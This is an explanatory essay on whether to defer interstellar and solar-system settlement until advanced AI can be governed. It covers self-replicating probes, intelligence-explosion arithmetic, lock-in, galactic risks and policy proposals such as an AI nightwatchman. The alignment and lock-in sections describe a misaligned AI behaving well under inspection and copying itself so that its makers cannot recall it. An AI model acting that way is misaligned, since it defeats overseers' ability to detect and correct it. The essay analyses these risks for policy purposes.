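# Deferring space settlement until the governance of advanced AI is stable

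## What space settlement is and why AI makes its timing matter

Space settlement means founding lasting, self-sustaining communities beyond Earth, or building machine industry there that keeps running without supplies from Earth. Nobody has done it. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and the long-term future argue that the most far-reaching form of settlement, sending out machines that could settle other stars, should wait until people can reliably control advanced AI and states can coordinate over it. A *deferral* is a restriction on settlement launches that lasts only until then. Whether it makes sense depends on what the machines could do after launch and how soon AI might make it possible to build them.

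### Three activities under one name

Talk of "settling space" runs together three activities that differ in what they need and in how easily anyone could undo them.

Satellites and scientific missions make up nearly all of what people launch today. By mid-2025, more than 10,000 satellites were operating in low Earth orbit, according to *Space governance*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. These satellites and missions depend on Earth throughout, and the proposal to defer settlement does not cover them.

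Settlement within the solar system would put people or industry on the Moon, on Mars or among the asteroids. The United States and China both have plans for a Moon base. Mars would be much harder to settle. Its air is about 1% as dense as Earth's, its surface receives around fifty times as much radiation, and its soil is toxic, so a first base would depend on deliveries of parts, fuel and people. It would become a settlement in the strict sense only once it could survive without them, which is also roughly when it could help humanity recover from a catastrophe on Earth.

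An interstellar probe is an uncrewed spacecraft sent to another star system. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, explain that messages take years to travel between such a probe and Earth, so mission control cannot steer it and it must carry enough AI to make its own decisions. Their simplest type, the "Explorer", carries out a science plan that people on Earth wrote in advance. Their "Founder" uses local material on a large scale, for instance to build a habitat before any humans arrive. Deferral mostly concerns probes like the Founder.

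The same rockets can lift all three kinds of cargo, which is partly why the activities are hard to tell apart. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the price of lifting a kilogram has dropped from roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

### How a self-replicating probe would work

A self-replicating probe could build copies of itself, and other machinery, from material it finds on arrival. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how a machine could copy itself. The machine reads a coded description of itself, builds what the description specifies, then copies the description and attaches it to the new machine, which can then do the same.

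*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) applies this idea to a spacecraft, and its design still illustrates the whole cycle well. Builders assemble and fuel the ship in orbit around Jupiter, whose atmosphere contains the helium-3 and deuterium that the ship's fusion engines burn. Fully fuelled, it weighs 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it propellant. The first stage fires for four years and brings the ship to about 12% of the speed of light. The ship coasts for 43 years to Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, drops the empty stage, turns to face backwards and brakes for about four more years. It then enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and lowers a 443-tonne package to the moon's surface.

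Freitas called the package SEED. It is an early version of what engineers now call a seed factory, the smallest set of machines that could grow into a full industry using local materials. It holds robots that mine, refine ore, work metal and assemble parts, plus two small balloon plants that float in the giant planet's atmosphere and collect fuel. For 500 years the seed mostly builds more of itself, until it has become a 346,000-tonne factory on the moon. The factory then spends another 500 years making one new ship and its fuel. That ship leaves for the next star, and the factory can start on another.

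Even if each generation takes a thousand years, self-replicating probes multiply quickly. Ellery (2022) calculates in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that if every probe makes two copies, 24 generations yield 424 billion probes, more than one for each star in the Milky Way. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, expects copying to take a few years at most, so most of the time would be spent in flight. He estimates that spreading across the galaxy would take about a million years.

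The word "imminent" in Ellery's title is optimistic. His evidence is that his group has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print circuitry, but most of the machine still has to be developed. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) estimated that a small probe could replicate about 70% of its own mass with current and near-term technology, using microchips brought from Earth. A probe that needs chips from Earth for every copy cannot keep multiplying in other star systems. Borgue and Hein also listed the weak AI of 2020 as an obstacle, and that judgement has become outdated much faster than the one about chips.

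### The fast version

Freitas's ship is enormous and slow. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked how quickly a civilisation could set out for every galaxy within reach if it sent very small craft. Both worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and were studying the Fermi paradox, the question of why nobody sees aliens if they are at all common. To sharpen the puzzle, they needed to show that travel between galaxies takes few resources. They used "exploratory engineering", which looks for designs that known physics allows and future engineers might plausibly reach, rather than forecasting what will be built.

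The plan starts by collecting energy with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. Automated machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They would use the power to mine rock, launch it into orbit and turn it into collectors, which would beam back more power for mining. Even with five years between mining a batch of material and switching on the collectors made from it, this process would take Mercury apart in about 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

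Fixed launchers then send the probes outward. These could be coilguns, which drive a projectile along a tube with magnetic fields. Since the launcher supplies the speed, a probe needs fuel only to stop. To stop a 30-gram payload travelling at 99% of the speed of light, a fusion rocket would need a starting mass of more than a billion tonnes, while an antimatter rocket would need about three kilograms. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each kind of braking to a speed it can handle. They send probes directly to each galaxy instead of from star to star. Each galaxy gets two probes at the lower speeds and forty at 99%, because dust grains would destroy most of the fast ones.

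| Braking method | Probe mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Probes launched | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
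| None (coasting) | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launch times assume that the swarm's entire output goes into the launchers. The paper's title comes from the fusion row. The galaxies in reach are a share of the reachable universe, which consists of the galaxies that a spacecraft leaving now could still get to despite the expansion of space. The probe masses are for the 30-gram payload.

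That payload is the assumption furthest from present engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg defend it by noting that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and an acorn can grow into an oak, but nobody has made anything artificial that comes close. As the last column of the table shows, a payload of 500 tonnes, which they take from Freitas as an upper limit, turns hours into centuries or millennia. The difference is negligible for their purpose, since 11,400 years is tiny compared with the age of a galaxy, but it is very large for a policy about the coming decades.

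Armstrong and Sandberg themselves think the weakest points are the efficiency of the rockets and the dust. If large grains were ten times more common than they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours. They also concede that dust inside the Milky Way may rule out launching straight from the Sun, and they suggest staging points a few kiloparsecs outside the galaxy. A kiloparsec is about 3,300 light-years, so the six hours would begin only after a first wave had travelled for ten thousand years or so. The objection matters much less for settling the Milky Way's own stars, because that needs far lower speeds.

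A settler in a hurry does not need the swarm either. One kilogram moving at 99% of the speed of light carries about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, roughly what humanity now uses in eight hours. This estimate leaves out the launcher's losses and the problem of stopping, but it suggests that energy would not limit the first few launches for long.

### Why AI could move the date

Armstrong and Sandberg supposed that humans would develop self-replicating machines and capable AI over the next few millennia. On that timetable, no government needs a policy on space settlement today. But the timetable could be much shorter if there is an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress that begins once AI systems do most AI research themselves. This would probably produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

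*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the arithmetic behind the idea. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the research effort that AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, because better software let the same chips run about ten times as many copies of a model and the number of chips available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold. This growth barely affects the world's total research effort while AI does only a small share of it. After AI matches the human total, its contribution becomes far larger than that of humans.

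To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold. That figure already allows for good ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. The paper's conservative case gives a ten-million-fold rise. Thinking is only part of research, though, and more of it would not make drug trials or particle accelerators run faster. The paper makes a further tenfold allowance for this and gives many examples of fields that need few experiments. It still rates a century of progress in a decade as more likely than not. It gives roughly even odds that AI can keep speeding up its own improvement through software alone.

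By early 2025, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best AI systems matched human experts on machine-learning problems with a time limit of up to about four hours. They still fell short on longer, complex problems that need some mix of creativity, trial and error, and independent work. The length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models could generally complete was doubling roughly every seven months. The paper estimated that if this trend continued, models would be able within three to six years to automate many tasks that take an expert up to a month.

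Taking a planet apart requires physical industry as well as ideas. The important step is what *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots replace human labor, factories build more factories, and output might double every few years or even every few months. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the same feedback loop in their proposal for taking Mercury apart.

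How much AI brings settlement forward depends on how far away the technology is at today's pace. If progress were ten times faster, a self-replicating machine that is 200 years away would arrive in 20 years, but one that is 2,000 years away would still take 200. Interstellar launches within decades therefore require self-replicating machines to be much closer than the loosest guess from 2013, or a speed-up well beyond tenfold. Either is plausible. The conservative case above gives more than 300 years of progress in the decade, before allowing for slow experiments, and according to the Forethought paper, settling other stars could become feasible soon after the first industry in space. This argument rests on trends, and nobody has a design to support it, but it is enough to make settlement a question for people now in office.

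### Alignment, lock-in and the long reflection

AI would both design and pilot the probe, and what the probe did on arrival would depend on the goals of the system aboard. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or society intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, possibly while behaving well under inspection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that there is no widely agreed method for aligning systems that outthink the people checking them.

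On Earth, developers can try to withdraw a faulty system, but after an interstellar launch they mostly lose that option. Suppose a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and its owners change their minds a year later. A radio message would take 99 years to catch up with it, and a second probe travelling at the same speed never would. A message would reach a slower probe sooner, but by then the probe may have made copies of itself, each carrying the original instructions. This is a case of lock-in, an outcome that is very hard to change once reached. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that the values and forms of government sent out with an early wave of probes could persist for an extraordinarily long time, regardless of who chose them.

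The idea of thinking carefully before taking such steps is called the long reflection, and it comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord describes a time when humanity has reduced the risk of destroying itself or its prospects to a low level and can consider, without hurry, what to do with the future. He has since explained that he did not mean it as an exact proposal. A writer at Forethought argues in *For A Deep Reflection* that AI could shorten the process, because AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. A speaker in an interview published by 80,000 Hours argued for deciding some things early, while all humans still live on one planet or just above it, because they will not be able to coordinate once they have dispersed far enough.

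Deferring space settlement is a more limited proposal than the long reflection, which would hold back irreversible steps until humanity had considered its aims. Deferral would delay one class of launches until people could govern AI reliably, so a person can support it and still think the long reflection is hopeless.

Delaying launches of this kind might be wise but still fail, because a single company or state with a rocket and a seed factory could ignore everyone else. Even an enforceable delay might sacrifice too much, since more distant galaxies become unreachable every year and a civilisation confined to one planet can lose everything at once. 80,000 Hours takes the danger of rushed expansion seriously, but warns that long delays in space may require more international agreement than countries can reach.

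## Why settling before AI governance is stable could do lasting harm

Four arguments support the view that early settlement could do irreparable damage. They concern disasters that spread between stars, values that never change, control of the Sun's energy, and competitive races and cruelty among settlers who live too far apart to govern. Some of the arguments rest on conflicting premises, so we cannot simply add their strengths together.

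### Disasters that spread

Toby Ord points out that settlements protect one another against local disasters. If an asteroid ruins one planet, people on the others can rebuild, so each extra settlement makes a total loss less likely. But some disasters might spread from one settlement to another. Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, calls these galactic existential risks, events that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation however large it had grown. Extra settlements give no protection against them, and each one is another place where such an event could start.

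Stone (2025) argues that at least one disaster of this kind is physically possible, that a single star system could trigger it on purpose or by accident, and that expansion without any common authority would create billions of systems that act independently. He concludes that one of them will eventually trigger one, and he wants a ban on interstellar travel until someone has a solution.

If each of N systems has an independent probability p of starting the disaster in a given century, the probability that at least one of them does so is

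1 − (1 − p)^N

The term in brackets is the chance that one system causes no disaster, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that none of them does. If N is 100 billion, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way, and p is one in a trillion, the chance of disaster is about 10% per century and 63% over ten centuries. To keep it to 1% per century, each system would have to reduce its risk to about one in ten trillion.

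The result depends almost entirely on p, which nobody knows. If p is one in ten billion, the civilisation would almost certainly perish within a century. If p is one in a quadrillion, the risk would be 0.01% per century, far below most estimates of the danger humanity faces now.

Ord has sketched how settlement's protective and harmful effects combine. Suppose each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone, and that survivors can resettle any planet that fails.

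| Settled planets | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one destroys everyone | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | almost zero | 63% | 63% |

With these invented inputs, six planets is the safest number. Other inputs would change that number, but as long as there is any risk that spreads, the first few settlements improve safety and later ones reduce it.

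Stone has listed candidates with rough numbers for each. The middle column is his guess at whether each could happen at all, and the last is his guess at whether it would end a galactic civilisation if it did.

| Danger | Possible? | Would end a galactic civilisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
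| Vacuum decay (a change in the state of empty space) | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter (hypothetical matter that converts ordinary matter on contact) | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interaction with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Social collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

Stone gave most of the speculative physics the same 10% probability and says a conservative figure would be nearer 1%. He also suspects that his list covers fewer than half of the real dangers. He says his confidence that any galactic risk is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies between 20% and 70% from day to day.

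Vacuum decay deserves the closest look because nobody could defend against it. The vacuum is the lowest-energy state we know of for the quantum fields that fill space. If a lower state exists, ours is metastable, meaning it lasts a very long time but could decay. A large enough bubble of the lower state would then grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about vacuum decay, and 20 answered. On average, they gave a 45.6% probability that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, a reported 18.8% probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger its decay. On the second question, eleven respondents answered zero, five answered 90% or more, and two answered 10% and 50%. Those answers imply an average of at least 25%, so the published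 figure appears to be a mistake. Several of the eleven argued that the universe began extremely hot and has since produced every condition that technology could, so a decay that anyone could trigger would have happened already. The five thought that a determined civilisation could eventually do whatever physics allows.

*Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) shows a gap in the argument from natural experiments. If the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, holds at energies far beyond any that physicists have tested, then on current measurements about a thousand Higgs bosons overlapping in one tiny region would trigger vacuum decay. This would take only about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram person one metre. But the arrangement is so particular that even violent collisions between a few particles practically never produce it. Cosmic rays collide in this way, so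 their safety is weak evidence about the safety of a machine built to produce the arrangement.

It is unclear whether anyone could build that machine. The 2026 essay *Destroying the universe* reviews the proposed methods and finds nearly all of them close to hopeless, because the Higgs bosons would have to converge as a single coordinated wave. It still estimates about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay somehow. Most of that probability comes from quantum gravity, where theory gives so little guidance that the estimate is close to a guess.

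According to the essay, the feat is very unlikely with the resources of one solar system. One method, colliding particles hard enough to make tiny black holes, seems to need engineering on the scale of a galaxy. If so, N in the formula is the number of actors who control a whole galaxy, rather than the 100 billion star systems, and there may never be more than a handful of such actors.

Hostile machines and hostile superintelligence raise no such doubts about physics, but defenders may usually beat them. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its weapon takes at least another century to arrive. It therefore has to guess at defences at least two centuries newer than those it has seen. The target can also shift position at random or surround itself with debris. Stone at first expected attackers to win, but now guesses that a system could hold off an equal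 rival's full effort with about a fifth of its own.

The formula also assumes that star systems act independently. If every settlement ran copies of one AI, or if settlers everywhere came to share the same values, 100 billion systems would in effect make one decision. If a shared AI design had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reckless enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk to the galaxy would be about one in a thousand whether there were ten copies or 100 billion. Stone accepts this and counts moral convergence among the best reasons to worry less. Ord notes that accidents could still increase with the number of settlements.

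But someone has to choose and test a common design before the first probe leaves, which is a reason to wait even for readers who find Stone's physics far-fetched. The cumulative argument has force only if an ordinary star system could trigger at least one danger that nobody can defend against. So far, nobody has identified such a danger with any confidence.

### Values that stay put

Even if none of Stone's disasters is possible, lock-in would remain a danger. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill published by Forethought, suggests that star systems may be much easier to hold than to take, and that AI may let whoever holds one keep the same goals indefinitely. If so, the first allocation of stars largely decides the final one. If people who launch before AI is under reliable control also choose their probes' goals hastily, or lose control of the choice, bad goals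 could last for as long as civilisation does.

MacAskill describes how goals might last that long. A ruling group writes a constitution and trains an AI whose goal is to enforce it. The group gives the AI authority over the police and military machines, and stores copies in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. As the AI's successors learn and change, the group reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on what the US Constitution means.

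The method works equally well for goals that nobody chose. A misaligned AI could store copies of itself and check its successors, and its makers could not recall it after an interstellar launch. This risk is the most direct reason to tie settlement to the state of AI in particular.

Even if a probe had well-chosen goals, people would still have to decide who gets which stars. If stars go to whoever arrives first, the groups most powerful at departure keep their advantage, and if governments auction them, the richest groups keep theirs. MacAskill adds that even a principled procedure could make a mistake permanent.

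Forethought argues that early choices about space settlement could matter for millions of years, which many people doubt, because advanced technology could remove the causes of political turnover. Empires fall and constitutions change because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and new inventions disrupt whoever is in power. Digital minds need not age, however, and designers could choose what the next generation wants. A society that had already discovered nearly everything would face few surprises. MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

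His answer shows how values could persist, but it is weaker evidence that they would, because that requires people or machines who want permanence, get the engineering right and meet no stronger rival. The same doubt applies to deferral, which is most valuable if early choices last. If their effects all fade, restrictions on settlement will fade too, along with any guiding rules that governments write into space law now, and deferral will achieve little.

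A faster probe launched later might also overtake a slow first one. Freitas's ship would take about 50 years to reach Barnard's Star, six light-years away. A craft that averaged half the speed of light would take 12 years, so it could leave 37 years after Freitas's ship and still arrive first. Lock-in is therefore mainly a worry if nobody can overtake the probes, or if there are too many to catch them all.

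The lock-in argument is also in tension with the cumulative argument. Stone's calculation depends on settlements drifting apart and behaving independently, whereas lock-in depends on them staying as they were. If settlements are easy to defend, some of the dangers Stone describes disappear, but the first owners of a star become harder to dislodge. Both harms could occur if some settlements change and others do not, but evidence for one tends to be evidence against the other.

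### The first to use the Sun

The third argument concerns energy within the solar system. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. The rest is almost entirely unused, and nobody owns it. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make its superiority permanent by being the first to exploit that energy on a large scale. It could outgrow the others without attacking anyone, until their resistance no longer mattered.

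Compound growth can turn a short head start into a large lead. If a leader's solar collectors double in number every year and a rival starts the same way five years later, the leader will have 32 times the rival's capacity until material or good orbits run short. Using an unpublished model that reworks Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a Dyson swarm, Stone estimates that a rival starting four years behind would have to spend about 80 times the leader's original investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader spent $500 million.

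There are several reasons to doubt that the race would go this way. Rivals with the same technology would have the same incentive to compete, and few would stay out of the race for four years. A latecomer could put its own collectors closer to the Sun and shade the leader's, or attack the leader's swarm while it was still small. The leader would also need machinery, none of which has been built, to turn the energy into goods, computation or weapons and send some of the output back across interplanetary distances.

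Space settlement may also come too late to affect which power dominates. If AI speeds up research and industry as much as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, the leading power might gain a decisive lead using factories on Earth, and harnessing the Sun's energy would only add to it. Settlement would decide the outcome only if no power had already gained such a lead. That could happen if several states develop advanced AI at about the same time or if treaties limit growth on Earth.

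A ban on interstellar probes alone would not stop anyone from seizing the Sun's energy, since a swarm around the Sun never leaves the solar system. This danger is an argument for a wider deferral that also covers self-sustaining industry inside the solar system. Forethought suggests limits on claiming resources both inside and outside it. MacAskill estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed resources in space would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of around a billion, at least while it lasted. That is a lot to ask of anyone who expects to win the race for those resources, but it also shows how much the losers would have to fear.

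The two kinds of launch are still connected. Stone points out that anyone who wanted to claim the galaxy would do better to take control of the Sun first, because the swarm could then power thousands of probes and interfere with everyone else's.

### Racing, and suffering out of reach

Even if nobody wins outright, the contest could waste a great deal. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. When many groups expand outwards and none can exclude the others, those at the frontier will tend to be the ones who put most of their resources into moving on, because settlers who stop to enjoy what they have found fall behind. Over many generations, this selection determines how people on the frontier behave, whatever their ancestors valued.

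Racing wastes energy. For example, two states might want the same star, 100 light-years away. A probe at 80% of the speed of light gets there in 125 years, and one at 99% in 101. The faster probe needs about nine times as much kinetic energy per kilogram and is far harder to stop at the star. If both states choose the faster probe, neither gains an advantage over the other, and each has used about nine times as much energy.

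That waste is a small share of what is at stake if the probes are as light as Armstrong and Sandberg's. Hanson's concern has more force when expansion goes in hops, because each generation can then burn what it finds to launch the next. Probes sent directly from home leave no chain of descendants for selection to act on. A race between states would more plausibly reduce the time spent on testing. A government that believes its rival will launch next month has little patience for another year of tests on the AI aboard, so racing makes lock-in of bad goals more likely.

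In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that large-scale space settlement would probably bring constant conflict and suffering on an unprecedented scale. Torres expected settlers on distant worlds to grow apart in body, culture and values, perhaps into separate species. In Torres's view, no government could keep the peace among them, because a message or a police force would take years or centuries to arrive. The argument borrows a premise from Thomas Hobbes, that rivals without a common ruler have reason to fear each other and to strike first. Milan Ćirković, in his reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, accepts that such risks belong in the discussion but calls the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive".

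The argument is weak where it moves from mutual fear to constant war. States on Earth fight neighbours they can reach, over land and trade. Two settlements a hundred light-years apart would share no border, and almost anything one could take from the other would be easier to collect nearby. If defence is as strong as Stone now thinks, attacking first would also be a poor way to become safe.

Marko Kovic's *Risks of space colonization* (2021) groups the dangers into setting the wrong priorities, departing from humane values, and conflict. Kovic argues that some of them could outweigh all the good that settlement might do. He accepts that settlement is humanity's best chance of long-term survival, so he asks for governance first, but he doubts that it will come in time. *Dark Skies* (2020), by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, is more sceptical and deals mostly with the solar system.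 Deudney argues that technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it, and that settlements beyond Earth could become hostile rivals. He would give up colonisation for the foreseeable future and keep the uses of space that serve people on Earth. His case therefore applies to Mars bases, which a ban on interstellar probes would not cover.

The cumulative formula also applies to cruelty without war, and it rests on fewer assumptions there. Stone argues that among billions of independent systems, some will very probably do terrible things, such as devoting the output of a star to running digital minds in torment. This requires no exotic physics, only that digital minds can suffer. It would be a moral disaster even if it never spread, and strong defences would make it worse because nobody could intervene. How much this should count against settlement depends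 on ethics as much as on prediction. Someone who adds up happiness and suffering might accept a few such places in a galaxy of flourishing ones, while someone who gives priority to preventing extreme suffering, as Kovic's argument does, might not accept even one.

Waiting would reduce the risk of war and cruelty between the stars only if a way to keep order across light-years becomes available in the meantime. If distance makes government permanently impossible, that risk is a reason never to go. Forethought describes one candidate, AI-enforced treaties between countries. Each party would give its military and police AI systems the goal of upholding the treaty, and each would inspect the other's systems to confirm that it had done so. Copies of these systems could travel with settlers, who would then not depend on messages from Earth. However, inspectors would need to read an AI's goals reliably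 from its internal workings, which they cannot yet do. An unjust treaty of this kind would also be as hard for settlers to escape as any other form of lock-in.

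## What the proposals would forbid, and which launches matter

Proposals to delay settlement differ in which launches they would hold back and for how long. William MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, a Forethought essay, lists possible restrictions. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) calls for a ban. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026. It has a supplement on governing space, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) turns an idea from that supplement into a condition on launches. 80,000 Hours doubts that delay would work and would prefer to agree on rules early.

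| Proposal | What it would restrict | When it would apply | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on claiming resources | Owning or using resources in orbit, in the solar system or beyond it | At once, or after an agreed trigger | Treaty members, or one leading state |
| Clause on leaving the solar system | Travel to other stars and claims to own them | From the date of the law that contains it | Drafters of the next space law or treaty |
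| Ban on interstellar travel | Every mission to another star | Until someone solves governance across a galaxy | Not specified |
| AI guard on every probe | Probes without the guard | From the first launch, which waits for the guard | Whoever inspects probes before launch |
| Rules agreed in advance | Conduct in space, such as property claims and weapons | Before settlement starts | States, by negotiation |

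### Limits, triggers and a clause

The strictest measure on MacAskill's list is a ban on owning or using certain kinds or quantities of space resources. A milder rule would require approval from several countries before anyone claimed or used them. He also lists norms and non-binding agreements, such as the US-led Artemis Accords on exploring the Moon. States could write restrictions into a treaty, but he thinks a leading country, namely the United States, could also do a lot alone by setting precedents. He notes, however, that the United States currently takes a very permissive view of private companies extracting space resources.

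Some restrictions could take effect only after a trigger occurs. MacAskill calls these "if... then" agreements and gives two examples of triggers: the start of an intelligence explosion, and a space economy that has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill suspects that officials ignore proposals on rapid expansion because they think it has almost no chance of happening within 10 to 30 years. The same scepticism might make them readier to sign a conditional agreement, because they would not expect its restrictions to take effect.

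The space industry could reach the 1% trigger by selling more satellite services such as broadband, without any move toward settlement. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the private space industry is worth a little over $300 billion and governments spend about $70 billion a year on space. World output is somewhat above $100 trillion a year, so on a broad definition the space economy is already about a third of the way to 1%. Nearly all of that is satellites, the services they provide and the rockets that launch them.

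If only goods produced off Earth count, the share today is practically zero and the agreement might start too late. An off-Earth industry that doubles every year would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's present economy to its full size in under seven years. The trigger would still give some warning of an attempt to seize the Sun's energy, which would need a great deal of industry, but little or no warning of a single small self-replicating probe.

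As a condition, an intelligence explosion matches the danger better but is harder to observe. A company will probably know before any government does that its AI systems do most of its research, and it may not want to announce it. Governments could then spend months arguing over whether the condition holds. MacAskill expects perhaps only a few years between people realising that widespread settlement is coming and settlement starting, so months of argument would use up much of that time.

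MacAskill's most modest proposal is a clause that drafters could add to any new space law or treaty. It would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would let a mission leave only if inspectors had verified that its purpose was scientific and not to acquire resources. He thinks an advocate could get such a clause adopted without much resistance, because hardly anyone has a stake in it yet. He points out that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 refers throughout to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as though the rest of the solar system were secondary.

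The proposals need an exemption for science, since Voyager 1 is already on its way out of the solar system and nobody objects. But judging launches by their purpose works badly for the machines that cause the most concern. Freitas designed his self-reproducing ship for exploration, yet it would still have built a huge factory on a moon. A probe that has to mine to do its science has both a permitted purpose and a forbidden one. A rule based on what a machine can do would be harder to get around than one based on its owners' purpose.

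MacAskill himself thinks the world will probably not choose to delay, so he works separately on how to divide space resources well.

### A ban, and a condition on each probe

Stone's ban is narrower than MacAskill's range of options because it leaves industry inside the solar system alone, but it would be much harder to end. Stone would prevent interstellar missions until people can be certain that a system of governance, travelling with the settlers or ahead of them, would either stop further spread or prevent disasters that could destroy a whole galaxy. The system would have to be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also have to identify every route to a galactic disaster or to astronomical suffering, observe anyone who started down one, and have the power to stop them. Stone says this is close to a description of God and that people may have to build a superintelligence first.

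The ban would therefore outlast the deferral that other writers have in mind. Governments could align AI, sign a treaty on its use and keep to it for decades, and still fall short of Stone's standard. He does not say who would enforce the ban. He cites a forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus that put the median date of the first interstellar mission at 2248, with a 25% chance of one by 2116. If those dates are right, a ban would not restrain anyone for a long time, so it matters now only if AI brings the dates forward.

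*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a forecast, proposes slowing down AI itself. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If superintelligence is what makes interstellar probes practical, the delay would also hold back the probes, without any rule about launches. By the end of the scenario, people hold tradable claims to shares of space, and rules forbid slavery and torture everywhere. The supplement on space suggests that, to enforce those claims far from Earth, every probe sent to colonise another star system might have to carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop the colony from sending out probes to seize what belongs to others.

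Forethought traces the name "nightwatchman" to the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "nightwatchman state" only protects people, property and contracts. Under Forethought's proposal, no probe could leave the solar system without a nightwatchman AI aboard. The AI would enforce a short code against stealing resources, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering. It would stay stronger than anyone else in the colony and would let no new probe leave without a copy of itself aboard.

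This condition means delay, which Forethought accepts. People would need time to design the AI and agree on its code. Forethought adds that it may be wise to wait until humanity is close to technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered nearly every possible technology, because designers won't know until then which dangers the AI must guard against. No one knows when humanity will reach that point, and it could be long after AI governance on Earth is stable.

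Forethought would probably oppose its own scheme without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. It also rejects letting colonists leave and govern themselves entirely. Together, these positions imply that if nobody can provide the guarantees, the probes should not be launched, and the condition would then work much like Stone's ban.

### Agreeing the rules first

80,000 Hours doubts that anyone could hold the launches back for long, because companies can gain from a large and growing industry, and governments want reconnaissance satellites and fear that a rival will come to dominate space. It expects more from settling early how to allocate property, how to resolve disputes over it, and which weapons to restrict.

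80,000 Hours argues that such agreement is possible because of how countries value the distant future. Any one nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive to a given date, so nations should discount far-off gains more steeply. A government might then make concessions on who owns other stars, because it would lose almost nothing today and would earn goodwill. 80,000 Hours concedes that governments may not behave this way in practice. The biggest space powers never accepted the 1979 Moon Agreement, which set demanding rules on natural resources in space. This is only partial evidence, since lunar mining was a nearer prospect than settling other stars.

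The same reasoning suggests that agreement will get harder to reach. Once governments believe that AI could put other stars within reach in ten years, owning them will no longer be a distant matter, and governments will probably become less generous. The best time to negotiate is therefore while most officials still think the subject is silly, though that is also when it is hardest to get them into the room. 80,000 Hours also takes seriously the objection that early negotiators might lock in worse rules than their successors would have chosen.

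Early rules and delay can go together. States would agree to MacAskill's clause in advance, and it would hold missions back until they agreed on more.

### When a later probe arrives first

The clause, the ban and the nightwatchman condition all treat departure from the solar system as the moment when control ends. Stone suspects that this may be too strict, because a mission in the next couple of decades would be slow and later spacecraft could catch up with it. He is uneasy about relying on that, partly because a star system may be easy to defend in the short term.

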